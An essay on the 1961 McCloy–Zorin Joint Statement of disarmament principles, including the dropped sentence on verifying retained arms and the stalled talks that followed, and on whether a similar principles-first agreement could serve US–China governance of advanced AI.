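# The 1961 McCloy–Zorin Accords as a precedent for AI agreements that settle principles first

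## What the 1961 Joint Statement said and what it left out

The United States and the Soviet Union published the Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations at the United Nations on 20 September 1961. The short text lists eight principles for negotiating the abolition of national armed forces. It is informally called the McCloy–Zorin Accords after its negotiators, John J. McCloy for President Kennedy and Valerian Zorin for the Soviet government. It is now of interest because two hostile powers wrote down shared principles before they had settled any limits or inspections, and some people propose the same order for agreements on advanced AI.

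### Background

General and complete disarmament meant abolishing all national armed forces and weapons except those a state needs for internal order, together with creating a United Nations peace force. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, put a programme for it before the UN General Assembly on 18 September 1959 and proposed completing it within four years. The hard part was verification, or checking that the other parties were doing what they had agreed to do, which diplomats of the period usually called "control". Khrushchev proposed postponing most of it. According to *Verification: The Soviet Stance, Its Past, Present and Future* (1990), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, inspectors would have free access everywhere only once disarmament was complete. Until then, the extent of inspection would depend on how far states had disarmed. In November 1959 the General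 Assembly adopted the goal of general and complete disarmament in resolution 1378.

Talks on how to get there collapsed within a year. In June 1960 the Soviet delegation walked out of the Geneva committee where five Western and five Eastern nations had been negotiating. On 30 March 1961 the American and Soviet governments told the General Assembly that they would try, between themselves, to restart the talks.

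McCloy, an elder statesman with standing in both American parties, advised Kennedy on disarmament, and Zorin was the Soviet ambassador to the UN. They negotiated in a year of high tension between their countries. James Goodby worked on the test-ban negotiations for the American arms control agency founded that September. His paper *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* describes a harsh summit in Vienna between Kennedy and Khrushchev, the building of the Berlin Wall, and the end of a moratorium on nuclear tests that had held since 1958. The Soviet Union announced at the end of August, in the middle of the disarmament talks, that it would test again, and it exploded the first device on 1 September.

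### Three rounds of talks

The first round ran in Washington from 19 to 30 June. McCloy wanted to begin with the negotiating forum. According to the State Department's *Telegram 5919 to certain diplomatic missions, June 19*, he asked the Soviets to return to the ten-nation committee and, if they would not, proposed adding ten more states, among them India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden. Zorin called the forum a secondary question and wanted to begin with general and complete disarmament.

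McCloy then handed over a two-paragraph American draft of principles. Under the draft, the purpose of the negotiations was to seek "the widest possible area of agreement" on measures leading to controlled universal disarmament, with effective verification "through the entire process". He said he wanted negotiators to be free to take first, second or final steps, whichever they could get.

At the last Washington session, which the State Department summarised in *Telegram 5878 to Certain Diplomatic Missions, June 30*, Zorin objected that "widest possible" was too vague and that the Americans seemed to reject a single treaty. He feared they meant to turn attention to isolated measures that involved control over armaments. He asked why, if they would accept a time limit for each measure, they would not add the limits up and set one for the whole programme. McCloy replied that the United States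 would work on one complete treaty but would not give up partial measures, which are limited arms agreements, such as a test ban, that states can reach without waiting for the whole programme.

The two men also disagreed about whether they needed principles. Zorin thought it senseless to begin a wider negotiation until the two powers had agreed on a statement of its task. McCloy said the United States would go ahead without one. So the Soviet Union demanded that they settle principles first, and the United States went along while insisting that it could do without them.

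The most revealing exchange of the second round, held in Moscow from 17 to 29 July, took place outside the formal talks. McCloy visited Khrushchev just after Kennedy had announced a military build-up over Berlin. The Soviet record, which the Wilson Center published as *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), begins with several pages of threats before Khrushchev turns to inspection. He argued that inspection before disarmament would be "nothing other than intelligence", and that a state that had seen the other's forces might lose interest in disarming. He wanted each stage to have its own inspection, limited to what the parties had agreed to do in that stage. Once nobody had armies or weapons, he said, there would be nothing left to spy on, and inspectors could go anywhere with no veto. But as long as the United States kept bases abroad, he would let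 nobody near Soviet missiles and launch pads.

In *Arms inspection* (1962), Lawrence Finkelstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace summarized the dispute as two opposing slogans, "no more control than there is disarmament" and "no more disarmament than there is control". Both are compatible with saying that disarmament and control should go together, which is roughly what the negotiators went on to write.

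On 28 July Zorin asked for a session to introduce a Soviet draft of the principles. The American embassy, in the State Department's *Telegram 305 from Moscow, July 28*, judged that the draft undercut the American complaint that Moscow was blocking progress by refusing to discuss principles. The embassy drew up a list of amendments, including a new eighth paragraph on early measures that reached the final text almost word for word. Another amendment concerned control, which in the Soviet draft was to "correspond to the extent, scope and nature of" the disarmament measures. The embassy wanted it to "depend upon the requirements for verification" of those measures, which would tie inspection to what others need to see in order to be sure, rather than to how much a state is destroying. The final text adopted the American idea.

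The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow round records that Secretary of State Dean Rusk did not expect agreement. McCloy asked for a recess, and each side politely blamed the other for the delay. According to the State Department's *Telegram 333 from Moscow, July 29*, McCloy regretted that the Soviet draft had come so late, and Zorin answered that the two sides would have made real progress if the Americans had accepted the Soviet view of the talks at the outset.

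The third round opened in New York on 6 September, after the Berlin Wall went up and the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. The State Department's *Telegram 428 to USUN, September 2* gave the US delegation a revised draft already close to the final text. It also told the delegation to make no unnecessary concessions, and warned that, given Berlin and the Soviet tests, an agreement on principles would be "a sham rather than reality". The two governments published their agreement on principles on 20 September.

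### The eight principles

Zorin and Stevenson (1961) sent the final text to the General Assembly as the *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations*. Principle 1 sets the goal: negotiators were to agree on a programme that would make disarmament "general and complete" and end war as a way of settling international problems. Reliable procedures for settling disputes peacefully were to accompany disarmament.

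Under Principle 2, states would keep only the non-nuclear arms and forces that the parties agreed were necessary for internal order and the safety of citizens, and they would supply manpower for a UN peace force. Under Principle 3, they would give up armed forces, bases, arms production, all stockpiles of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the missiles and aircraft to deliver them, general staffs, military schools and military budgets.

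Under Principle 4, disarmament would proceed in stages, each with a time limit. Before moving to the next stage, the parties would review the one just ending and decide that every measure in it had been carried out and verified. Any extra verification arrangements for the next stage would also have to be ready to operate, "when appropriate". A suspicious state could therefore stop between stages. The two governments did not specify who would make the decision or what would happen if the parties disagreed. They also did not set the time limit for the whole programme that Zorin had requested in June.

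Under Principle 5, no state or group of states should gain a military advantage at any stage, and security should be equal for all. This was hard to object to in the abstract, but the two arsenals were so different that almost any first cut could look unfair to somebody. The United Nations' *First Committee, 1195th Meeting* (1961) records Zorin making such an objection in November. The American plan for the first stage included measures on missiles and other delivery vehicles, in which he claimed the Soviet Union was ahead. He said it left out foreign bases, which by his account the United States had and the Soviet Union did not. On his reading, the plan therefore broke a principle that the Americans had just accepted.

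In principle 6, the two governments called for disarmament to take place from beginning to end under "strict and effective international control", so that every party could be sure the others were honouring their obligations. A new International Disarmament Organization, within the UN framework and open to all parties, would employ the inspectors. They would have "unrestricted access without veto" to every place they needed to see to verify compliance. "Without veto" meant that no government could block an inspection, as permanent members of the Security Council can block its resolutions. Soviet agreement to this was significant, though Khrushchev had said much the same to McCloy in July about a world that had already disarmed.

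The access was conditional, however. Inspectors could go wherever verification made it necessary, and the amount of control at each stage depended on "the requirements for verification of the disarmament measures being carried out". Those requirements depended on what the inspectors had to verify. To watch missiles being cut up, they needed access to the place where that happened, but to make sure that no other missiles existed, they might need access to the whole country.

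Principle 7 covers keeping the peace in a disarmed world. States would supply agreed manpower for a UN force equipped with agreed types of arms and strong enough to deter or suppress any use of force against the purposes of the UN. The statement did not settle who would command the force. Khrushchev had told McCloy that he wanted a "troika" in charge of it, with Western, socialist and neutral states sharing control.

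Principle 8 addressed the June argument about partial measures. States were to seek the widest possible agreement at the earliest possible date and to keep working without interruption until they agreed on the total programme. Meanwhile, they could agree on early measures and carry them out, provided that these did not prejudice progress on the total programme and that they would "facilitate and form part of that programme". This allowed the early steps McCloy wanted while tying each one to the final goal, as Zorin wanted.

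The formula in principle 8 did not specify which steps qualified, and by November each delegation was using it to support its own list. The Americans wanted to sign a nuclear test ban at once. Zorin told the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, that a test ban, a halt to producing nuclear material for weapons and the other early steps Kennedy had proposed could take effect only as part of general and complete disarmament. But he thought the steps on his own list could go ahead independently, including a freeze on military budgets, a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, and nuclear-free zones.

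### The dropped sentence

McCloy presented the American draft to Zorin on 14 September. By 18 September Zorin had accepted all of it except one sentence at the end of the paragraph on control. That sentence required verification to ensure both that the agreed reductions took place and that the forces and weapons each side kept, its retained arms, stayed within the agreed levels at every stage.

Suppose a state has 1,000 missiles and agrees to destroy 300. On the Soviet view, inspectors would watch the destruction of the 300. On the American view, they would also have to confirm that only 700 remained and that the state was not building replacements.

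The American negotiators had to give up either the sentence or the agreement. On 18 September, in *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, McCloy and Arthur Dean, who led the American side in the test-ban talks, advised Washington to drop the sentence. They asked for the telegram to reach the President by eight the next morning.

McCloy and Dean saw one main danger in agreeing on principles, that people could portray the agreement as "more meaningful than it actually is". But they thought refusing would look like a pretext, since the Soviets had accepted an American text with a single exception. Refusing would look even stranger because the United States had always said it would negotiate without any agreed principles. The Soviets were asking it only to leave the question for later, without prejudice to either side, and it would not have to change its position. Agreement would also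 break what McCloy and Dean called the Soviet "monopoly" on general and complete disarmament and give the idea "a distinctly American twist".

They then listed four ways to keep the American position on record. The United States would file with the UN a memorandum it had already given the Soviets. McCloy would write to Zorin restating the demand. The American disarmament plan, due within days, would include the demand in its preamble, and American speakers would repeat it in the UN debate. They also wanted the press to understand that the statement was only a limited step that removed an obstacle to resuming talks.

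These are mostly arguments about how a refusal would look. McCloy and Dean gave no reason to expect the Soviets to accept inspection of retained arms later. They recommended deletion because the United States could use later negotiations to regain anything it lost by the omission.

Rusk agreed without enthusiasm. On 19 September he telephoned McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, and said he was sure they could live with it, provided officials explained carefully to the press that "it is not a disarmament agreement or plan". The last session of the talks took place that day.

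McCloy and Zorin exchanged letters on 20 September, the date of the Joint Statement. McCloy wrote that verifying retained forces and armaments, as well as disarmament measures, was "a key element in the United States position". According to the document list of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the United States sent the General Assembly a letter that day containing McCloy's letter and the memorandum, and the Soviet government followed with its own account of the talks two days later.

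Zorin told the First Committee on 15 November that control had to be over disarmament and not over the weapons a state kept. Inspecting those weapons, he argued, would do nothing to enforce disarmament and would give an advantage to states with aggressive intentions. He called it "a legalized espionage system". Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador, answered that verifying the destruction of one weapon was pointless if two others might be in production to replace it. Arsenals could then be larger after the first stage than before it, and states would "disarm in public while remaining perfectly free to rearm in private".

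Both objections were reasonable. Finkelstein pointed out that the Soviet Union depended on secrecy for its military strength far more than the West did, so it would have lost a real military advantage by allowing a count of the weapons it still held. Stevenson was right that no one can tell from a record of destroyed weapons how many are left.

Without the sentence, each government could sign principle 6 and interpret it in its own way. McCloy wrote his letter to prevent the Soviet interpretation from prevailing by default, but the letter could not bind Zorin to the American one. In November Zorin complained that the Americans were "trying to read into those principles a meaning" that would only complicate matters. Stevenson concluded that the Soviet position appeared unchanged.

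Newspaper readers had less chance of noticing the gap. NZPA-Reuter's *Agreement On Aim Of Arms Talks*, which a New Zealand paper printed on 22 September, began with the failure to agree on how to resume talks. It then reported the view in diplomatic circles that the statement was "a major breakthrough", and gave the promise of unrestricted access without veto nearly in full. It did not mention the missing sentence or the letters.

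### What kind of document it was

In the Joint Statement, the two governments agreed to "recommend" the principles as the basis for future multilateral negotiations. It was not a treaty, although the word "accords" suggests one. Neither government committed to destroying weapons or admitting inspectors, and legislatures had nothing to ratify. On the first day in Washington, McCloy had told Zorin that they could only make joint recommendations to their allies and partners.

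The two ambassadors, Zorin and Stevenson, signed the letter of 20 September that sent the Joint Statement to the President of the General Assembly. In the report enclosed with it, they acknowledged that the two governments had agreed on principles for a negotiation but had not been able to agree on the composition of a negotiating body. McCloy had raised the question of the forum at the opening session three months earlier. In November Stevenson was still offering to add ten states to the old committee, while Zorin wanted equal numbers of socialist, Western and neutral states.

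The United States and the Soviet Union agreed before the end of the year to create the Eighteen-Nation Committee, which began work in Geneva in March 1962. The General Assembly welcomed the Joint Statement in resolution 1722 on 20 December 1961, the closing day of the first part of its session, according to the United Nations' *Index to Proceedings of the General Assembly* (1962). The statement was three months old by then, though some accounts give 20 December as the date it was signed.

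## Why the disarmament talks stalled

The Eighteen-Nation Committee first met in Geneva on 14 March 1962, with the Soviet and American foreign ministers present. Its members were the ten states of the committee that had broken up in 1960 and eight neutral ones: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). France refused to attend. According to *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965), a history prepared under contract to the American arms control agency, the full meetings dealt with general and complete disarmament, a committee of the whole took up partial measures, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated on a nuclear test ban in a subcommittee.

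Within five weeks each superpower had given the delegates a complete plan. According to their report to the United Nations, the delegates considered both plans in the light of the Joint Statement. McCloy and Zorin had put off deciding whether inspectors could check the arms that a state kept, and that question now fell to the delegates.

### Counting the weapons that remain

Suppose the state in the earlier example, which declares 1,000 missiles and destroys 300, actually started with 1,400. It now has 1,100 left instead of 700, more than it declared before disarming. Inspectors cannot detect this by watching the destruction, because they see the same 300 missiles cut up in both cases. To find out whether 700 or 1,100 remain, they would have to look elsewhere in the country.

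The 400 hidden missiles matter more as disarmament goes on. Against a rival that honestly cut its missiles from 1,000 to 700, the cheating state has an advantage of about 1.6 to 1. If both sides then destroy everything they have declared, the cheating state has 400 missiles and the rival has none. A cautious state would therefore want the most thorough inspection before the last cuts, but the Soviet government offered that inspection only after those cuts.

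In its proposals of May 1955, Moscow acknowledged that states could hide nuclear stockpiles and warned that an agreement to inspect factories would "create a false sense of security", as Clemens and Griffiths recount. Yet in the 1960 talks it refused to let anyone verify the starting figures from which states would make their cuts. It objected that a search for hidden weapons would also be a search for targets. For example, inspectors who looked everywhere to confirm that a country had only 1,000 missiles would learn where those missiles were.

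This secrecy was valuable to Moscow because its missile force was small. A US National Intelligence Estimate dated 21 September 1961, the day after the Joint Statement, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. An honest count would have shown that the lead in missiles Zorin claimed that November was false. A list of locations would have been worse, since an attacker who knew where to aim could hope to destroy so small a force in a single strike. A government with fewer missiles than it claims has as good a reason to keep inspectors out as one with more, though American negotiators tended to treat the refusal as a sign that Moscow wanted room to cheat.

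### The Soviet and American plans

The USSR Government submitted a draft treaty on 15 March 1962. The United States followed on 18 April with an outline of a treaty, which its Arms Control and Disarmament Agency published as *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962). Both plans led to general and complete disarmament in three stages, but they differed on almost everything about how to get there.

| | Soviet draft treaty, March 1962 | US outline, April 1962 |
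|---|---|---|
| Length | Four years, including six months of preparation | Three years for stage one, three for stage two, and an agreed period for stage three |
| First-stage cuts | Soviet and US forces fall to 1.7 million each, with arms in proportion | Soviet and US forces fall to 2.1 million each, with 30 per cent off each type of major weapon |
| Nuclear delivery vehicles | All go in stage one, including every submarine | 30 per cent go in stage one, half of the rest in stage two, the remainder in stage three |
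| Foreign bases | All close in stage one, and foreign troops go home | Cuts to bases, at home or abroad, begin in stage two |
| Inspection | Inspectors watch each measure; they can go anywhere only after complete disarmament | Inspectors watch each measure and also check retained arms from stage one |
| Peace force | National units serve the Security Council; three groups of states share command equally | A UN Peace Force starts in stage two and grows until it can keep the peace in a disarmed world |

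Each government took much of its text from the Joint Statement. Article 1 of the Soviet draft repeated its rules on moving between stages and on avoiding military advantage almost word for word, and the Americans copied its promise of "unrestricted access without veto". But each side resolved the Joint Statement's ambiguities in its own favour. Article 2 of the Soviet draft subjected every disarmament measure to the control "necessary for verification of that measure", which covers the 300 missiles but not the 700. The American guiding principles said verification must ensure that "agreed levels of armaments and armed forces were not exceeded", which restored the substance of the sentence McCloy had given up seven months earlier.

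The two sides also interpreted the rule against military advantage differently. A 30 per cent cut treats both sides alike in that it preserves the ratio between their forces. If one has 100 long-range missiles and the other 20, they end up with 70 and 14. To the side with 20, that looks like permanent inferiority, particularly while the other side keeps its foreign bases for at least three more years. Abolishing all delivery vehicles and foreign bases within 15 months also treats both sides alike, since both go to zero. But the United States relied on bombers, missiles and overseas bases to defend allies an ocean away, while the Soviet army was already in Europe. Clemens and Griffiths say an earlier Soviet plan with the same first stage would have ended the main American and British means of deterrence, and they call those parts of the plan "absolutely unacceptable".

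The two delegations soon disagreed even about wording. Their joint text of the opening part of a treaty, the United Nations' *Working draft of Part I of the treaty*, still had the words "in a peaceful world" in brackets in its title. The Americans wanted the phrase. Zorin had objected to it in April, when the delegates were discussing the preamble, arguing that outside regulation of how countries develop would hold back national liberation movements and social change.

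### Inspection by zones

The American outline did contain an attempt at a compromise on retained arms. The extent of inspection would depend on "the amount of disarmament being undertaken" and on the risk that violations posed to the other parties. The first half of that formula is close to what Khrushchev had wanted. The United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency then gave an example of how it might work, which became known as zonal inspection:

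1. Each state divides its territory into an agreed number of zones.
2. At the start of each step of disarmament, it declares the total weapons and forces in each zone, without saying where in the zone they are.
3. The other side chooses a zone to inspect.
4. The host then reveals the exact locations in that zone. Inspectors search it from the air and on the ground, while other arrangements guard against anyone secretly moving weapons in or out.
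5. The zone stays open to further inspection as the inspectors move on to others. By the end of stage three they have covered the whole country.

The scheme works like an audit of a sample. Suppose the state with 400 hidden missiles is divided into ten zones and has spread the missiles over four of them. If inspectors find everything in the zones they search, they have a 40 per cent chance of catching the violation by searching one zone at random and an 83 per cent chance by searching three. Three searches expose only three-tenths of the host's territory. If all 400 missiles are in a single zone, the chances fall to 10 and 30 per cent. The method therefore deters large, scattered violations better than small, concentrated ones, and its effectiveness depends on how many zones inspectors search early on.

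The Soviet delegation rejected zonal inspection that April as "inspection prior to disarmament" and therefore as espionage. The details suggest why the compromise did little for Moscow. Adding up the declared totals for the zones would have revealed the size of the Soviet force on the first day. The Soviet Union had perhaps two dozen launchers, so a single zone chosen for inspection could have contained a large share of them, and that zone would have stayed open to inspectors permanently. In return, under the American timetable, both sides would have cut their weapons by a tenth in the first year.

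The Americans had left the number of zones and the schedule blank, so the Soviet delegates were rejecting inspection by zone itself rather than a particular quota. They could have proposed a slower schedule or a later start, but they did not. The Americans would not begin large cuts without some check on the arms that remained.

### The offer to keep some missiles

Soviet negotiators changed their position on other points that summer. On 16 July 1962 they accepted the American figure of 30 per cent for first-stage cuts in conventional arms, but applied it to all such arms, including light weapons that inspectors could hardly count. On 24 July the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, offered to extend the programme from four years to five and to meet halfway on troop numbers, at 1.9 million. The halfway point was inexact because the American figure covered uniformed personnel and the Soviet figure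 included civilian employees. The Americans changed less. *Question of General and Complete Disarmament* (Stevenson, 1962), a submission to the UN, contains two amendments that the US government made in August, on the procedure for moving between stages and on limits to arms production.

The most important Soviet change came on 21 September 1962, when Gromyko told the General Assembly that the Soviet Union and the United States could each keep some missiles after the first stage. He limited these to an agreed number of intercontinental, anti-missile and anti-aircraft missiles, and the Soviet amendment confined them to the two countries' own territory until the end of the second stage. Diplomats called this the "nuclear umbrella".

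Letting both sides keep some missiles reduces the danger from hidden ones. If both sides agree to destroy every missile, a side that secretly keeps 20 faces a defenceless rival. If each openly keeps 100 instead, hiding another 20 gives the cheat only 120 against 100, and it still has to fear retaliation. Inspection is still necessary, but inspectors no longer have to find every missile.

When Western diplomats asked for details in November, the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, replied that they must first accept the idea in principle. According to Clemens and Griffiths, Moscow said in March 1963 that it would permit inspection of the launch pads. On 19 September 1963 Gromyko, speaking for the Soviet Union at the General Assembly, extended the offer to the end of stage three. He added that control over the remaining missiles and their warheads should begin at the start of stage two. This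 was a concession, because the Soviet government was now accepting inspection of some of the arms it would retain. But it applied only to declared missiles and gave inspectors no new right to look for others. Gromyko did not name a number on either occasion.

### Explanations for the stall

Disagreement over inspection is the strongest candidate for the main cause. In their summary of the comprehensive Soviet plans from late 1956 to late 1962, Clemens and Griffiths put inadequate inspection first among the faults the plans shared, and single out the refusal to allow verification of existing arms. The Soviets maintained that refusal even as the timetable, the order of the cuts and East–West relations changed.

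Solving the inspection problem would still not have produced a treaty. Even if each government could have counted every weapon in the other's territory from space in 1962, the United States would have had no more reason to scrap its whole deterrent in 15 months, and the Soviet Union would still have complained about the bases. The two disputes were also hard to separate. As Finkelstein had pointed out, secrecy was part of Soviet military strength. Giving inspectors access would therefore have changed the military balance before either side had destroyed many weapons.

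Many contemporaries thought neither side was serious about its plan. Clemens and Griffiths conclude that Moscow seems not to have expected or sought serious negotiation on its proposals of 1957 to 1962, and that it made them "mainly for propaganda purposes". American motives were also mixed. The State Department's instructions for the September 1961 talks, quoted in an editors' note to McCloy and Dean's telegram, recommended resuming them to "maintain our posture of reasonableness" while the Soviets were in a "highly vulnerable propaganda position".

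Propaganda explains the sweeping deadlines and the speeches well, but it is a weaker explanation for the Soviet changes of 1962 and 1963, several of which answered specific Western objections. Clemens and Griffiths themselves rate the late-1962 position as more workable than the earlier ones. Public hostility was also a poor guide to intentions in this period. On 26 April 1963, when the American delegate first mentioned that a hotline agreement was possible, the Soviet delegate fiercely attacked the West, yet the two governments signed the agreement eight weeks later. In a companion study, *Soviet Interests in Arms Control and Disarmament* (1965), Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths warn that a conciliatory position on disarmament could have been a sincere attempt to reduce the danger of war or merely a way of easing tension. They had no access to Soviet participants and could not confidently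 tell which it was.

The crises over Berlin and Cuba damaged trust, and the Cuban crisis also bore directly on inspection. Gromyko, speaking for the Soviet Union, offered to keep missiles only on Soviet and American soil, and in the same speech denied that Cuba was building up forces that could threaten the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Soviet technicians were preparing launch pads for nuclear missiles in Cuba at the time. An American spy plane found the evidence about three weeks after the speech, which gave anyone who doubted Soviet declarations a very strong argument for searching undeclared sites.

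Crises alone do not explain when the talks progressed and when they stalled. McCloy and Zorin reached their agreement at the height of the Berlin crisis, while McCloy and Dean were warning Washington that the agreement was no reason to relax over the city. After Cuba, relations improved enough for a test ban, but the talks on general disarmament still made no progress. When the Eighteen-Nation Committee met again in January 1964, the Soviet delegation rejected American proposals to freeze strategic delivery vehicles and cut bombers.

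Present-day admirers of the McCloy–Zorin Accords tend to see the period as a lost chance, and they have a case. Two hostile governments had agreed on the end state in some detail, and each had then written plans for reaching it. Within two years, the Soviet Union had accepted a minimum nuclear deterrent and inspection of the missiles in it. Western governments could have accepted this nuclear umbrella in principle, as Tsarapkin asked, and found out how many missiles Moscow had in mind. They would have given up little, since the United States had already accepted a much broader set of principles on the grounds that it could protect its position later.

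The sceptical reading fits more of the record. The Soviet government never agreed to let inspectors look for undeclared weapons before disarmament was complete, and the American government never offered large cuts without such inspections. If the two governments missed a chance, it was the umbrella proposal of 1962–63, which had no basis in the Joint Statement. Principle 3 called for states to eliminate all means of delivering nuclear weapons, and the statement does not mention keeping a reserve in the meantime.

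### What the two governments agreed instead

The agreements that followed were small, and negotiators reached the main ones largely in private. On 5 April 1963 the Soviet delegate accepted an American proposal for a direct communications link between Moscow and Washington "immediately, without waiting for general and complete disarmament". The two governments signed the hotline agreement on 20 June.

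The partial test ban followed in August. The negotiators had been stuck on underground tests, which are hard to distinguish from earthquakes at a distance. Kennedy had asked for eight to ten on-site inspections a year, and the Western side later came down to seven, but Khrushchev had offered only two or three. After the leaders exchanged letters, American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and solved the problem by leaving underground tests out. Ten days later they initialled a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. McCloy and Zorin had also reached agreement by omitting the part that required inspection, but the test ban, unlike their accords, required the parties to stop doing something.

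Some later arms control measures can be traced to the disarmament plans. The United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's outline listed "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government among its first-stage measures, and the Soviet government added a clause in nearly the same words to its draft in July 1962. Both plans also contained first-stage bans on nuclear tests, on weapons of mass destruction in orbit and on the transfer of nuclear weapons to states without them. By 1968 each of these measures had become the subject of an agreement or a joint undertaking, none of which required inspectors to count Soviet or American weapons.

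The Joint Statement deserves limited credit for the hotline and the test ban. It led to the disarmament plans and helped restart the talks in which delegates discussed them. But the test-ban talks had begun in 1958, and Zorin had used Principle 8 to argue that a test ban should wait for the whole disarmament programme. The hotline and the test ban became possible once Moscow stopped insisting on that link.

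*Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) traces the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 to a more immediate cause, a bargain between Washington and Moscow reached between 1964 and 1966. The United States had been planning a nuclear-armed NATO fleet, which the Soviet government feared would bring West Germany closer to the bomb. The two sides settled on an arrangement for NATO that preserved the status quo and denied West Germany its own nuclear weapons. McDonnell also finds, from three Cold War cases, that such cooperation is more likely when neither side expects the other to gain an edge, when leaders can look years ahead, and when cheating is hard to hide. General disarmament in 1962 met the first and last of these conditions poorly.

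The wording of the 1961 Joint Statement survives most clearly in Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The parties undertake to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race, on nuclear disarmament and on "a treaty on general and complete disarmament under strict and effective international control". The last five words also appear in Principle 6 of the Joint Statement. The Soviet and American drafts of August 1967 had no such article. The two governments added it after Mexico and other states without nuclear weapons pressed for a commitment to disarmament in return for their own commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons. Unlike the Joint Statement, Article VI is legally binding, but it contains no deadline for disarmament and no rule on inspecting the arms that states retain.

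## What agreeing on principles first means for AI

In a principles-first agreement such as the Joint Statement, states write down the goals they share and the rules for negotiating before they settle limits, definitions and inspection. An AI version might be a page long. The United States and China could agree that nobody should build an AI system that people cannot control, that restrictions should not give either country an advantage over the other, that each should be able to check on the other, and that they would keep negotiating until they had a treaty. They would leave open which systems to restrict, how much computing power a developer could use, and whose inspectors could enter which data centres.

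A principles-first agreement, in the sense used here, also sets rules for the negotiations that follow. McCloy and Zorin did this when they agreed, for example, that disarmament should proceed in stages. Governments often announce a shared principle without planning to negotiate anything. If two leaders say only that humans should stay in charge of AI, they have stated a principle but have not made a principles-first agreement.

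States could also begin in other ways. The table shows how each might deal with the danger that a developer trains a model too powerful to control.

| Starting point | What states settle first | What they leave for later | An AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles-first agreement | Goals and rules for negotiating, usually without legal force | Limits, definitions and inspection | Two governments declare that neither should train such a model and promise to negotiate limits |
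| Framework convention | Binding general duties and a body in which the parties meet | Specific limits, which go into protocols | Parties accept a legal duty to prevent such training, and a later protocol caps the size of training runs |
| Detailed treaty | Limits, definitions, inspection and penalties | Updates to the numbers | Parties ban training above a stated size and admit inspectors to data centres |
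| Narrow practical step | One procedure or exchange of information | Everything else, perhaps for good | Each government promises to warn the other if a model escapes control |

### Binding frameworks and detailed treaties

A framework convention also postpones specific targets, but it is a treaty, so states that join take on legal duties at once. The best-known case is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which states accepted a general duty to protect the ozone layer. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they set percentages and dates for cutting the chemicals that were destroying it. The legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas have argued for a framework convention on AI.

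A framework convention suits AI in one respect, because numerical limits go out of date quickly. A cap on computing power that looks strict when diplomats draft it may be generous by the time legislatures approve it, because developers learn to train better models on the same chips. States could revise the cap in a protocol without changing the convention. But a state can join the convention and stay out of the protocol, as the United States did when it ratified the 1992 climate convention but not the Kyoto Protocol. The Council of Europe opened a framework convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it leaves out national defence. China took no part in drafting it.

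The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has written the fullest example of a detailed treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, mainly by controlling compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing, and would require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. By an estimate the paper cites, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 operations to train its R1 model, four times the proposed limit.

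MIRI's *Summary* of the draft's fifteen articles describes how inspections would work. States would move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored facilities. American and Chinese inspectors on site would have to approve training runs in the monitored range. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would also search for chips that developers already own. These measures correspond to the sentence McCloy gave up in 1961, because the parties would check what each state still has as well as what it has promised to stop doing. However, an executive council, at first just the United States and China, would have to approve short-notice inspections unanimously, so either government could apparently veto one.

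Scher and colleagues include inspection in their proposed agreement from the start because the parties do not trust each other. They say the political will for such an agreement does not exist, but they write out the full agreement now so that leaders will have measures ready to adopt if they suddenly decide to act. They also argue that monitoring will get harder the longer leaders wait, because more chips will have spread.

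Yet MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the full treaty immediately. On the path it considers plausible, the United States and China begin with a joint commitment not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Each tracks its own chips, and research on verification starts. The two governments next set up secure channels between officials and give advance notice of major training runs, and only then do they negotiate verifiable limits. MIRI's path therefore also starts with a modest shared principle. Unlike in 1961, however, the governments start developing the means of inspection alongside the principle, and they have a draft of the full treaty to work towards.

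### Arguments over where to begin

Writers on AI seldom cite the McCloy–Zorin Accords as a template, so the case for using them as a precedent has to draw on the broader argument for settling principles first.

Rufo Guerreschi's campaign for an AI treaty starts with national leaders. He convened the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI in July 2024, naming it after the 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. He wants Trump and Xi to lead a global treaty that would at least prevent superintelligence and grave misuse and reduce the concentration of power and wealth. He argues that a safe way of building AI is of little use unless every leading laboratory has to adopt it, and that a treaty can require this only if both the United States and China sign. Since Xi has repeatedly called for global AI governance, the coalition focuses on about a dozen people who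 might persuade Trump.

Guerreschi promises "a more effective treaty-making model" than the one that failed in 1946. The fundraising updates of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI describe a 356-page strategic memo that includes treaty-making frameworks and means of enforcement. The coalition is small and spends about $7,500 a month. It held a first roundtable in Washington in September 2026, then turned the programme into private consultations on what the treaty would look like. The campaign is principles-first only in a loose sense. It wants the two leaders to commit to a treaty and its basic aims while the contents are still under discussion, but it also wants the result to be binding and enforceable. The original Baruch Plan took nearly the opposite order. Washington would have kept its atomic bombs until international control was working, while Moscow wanted to ban the bombs first.

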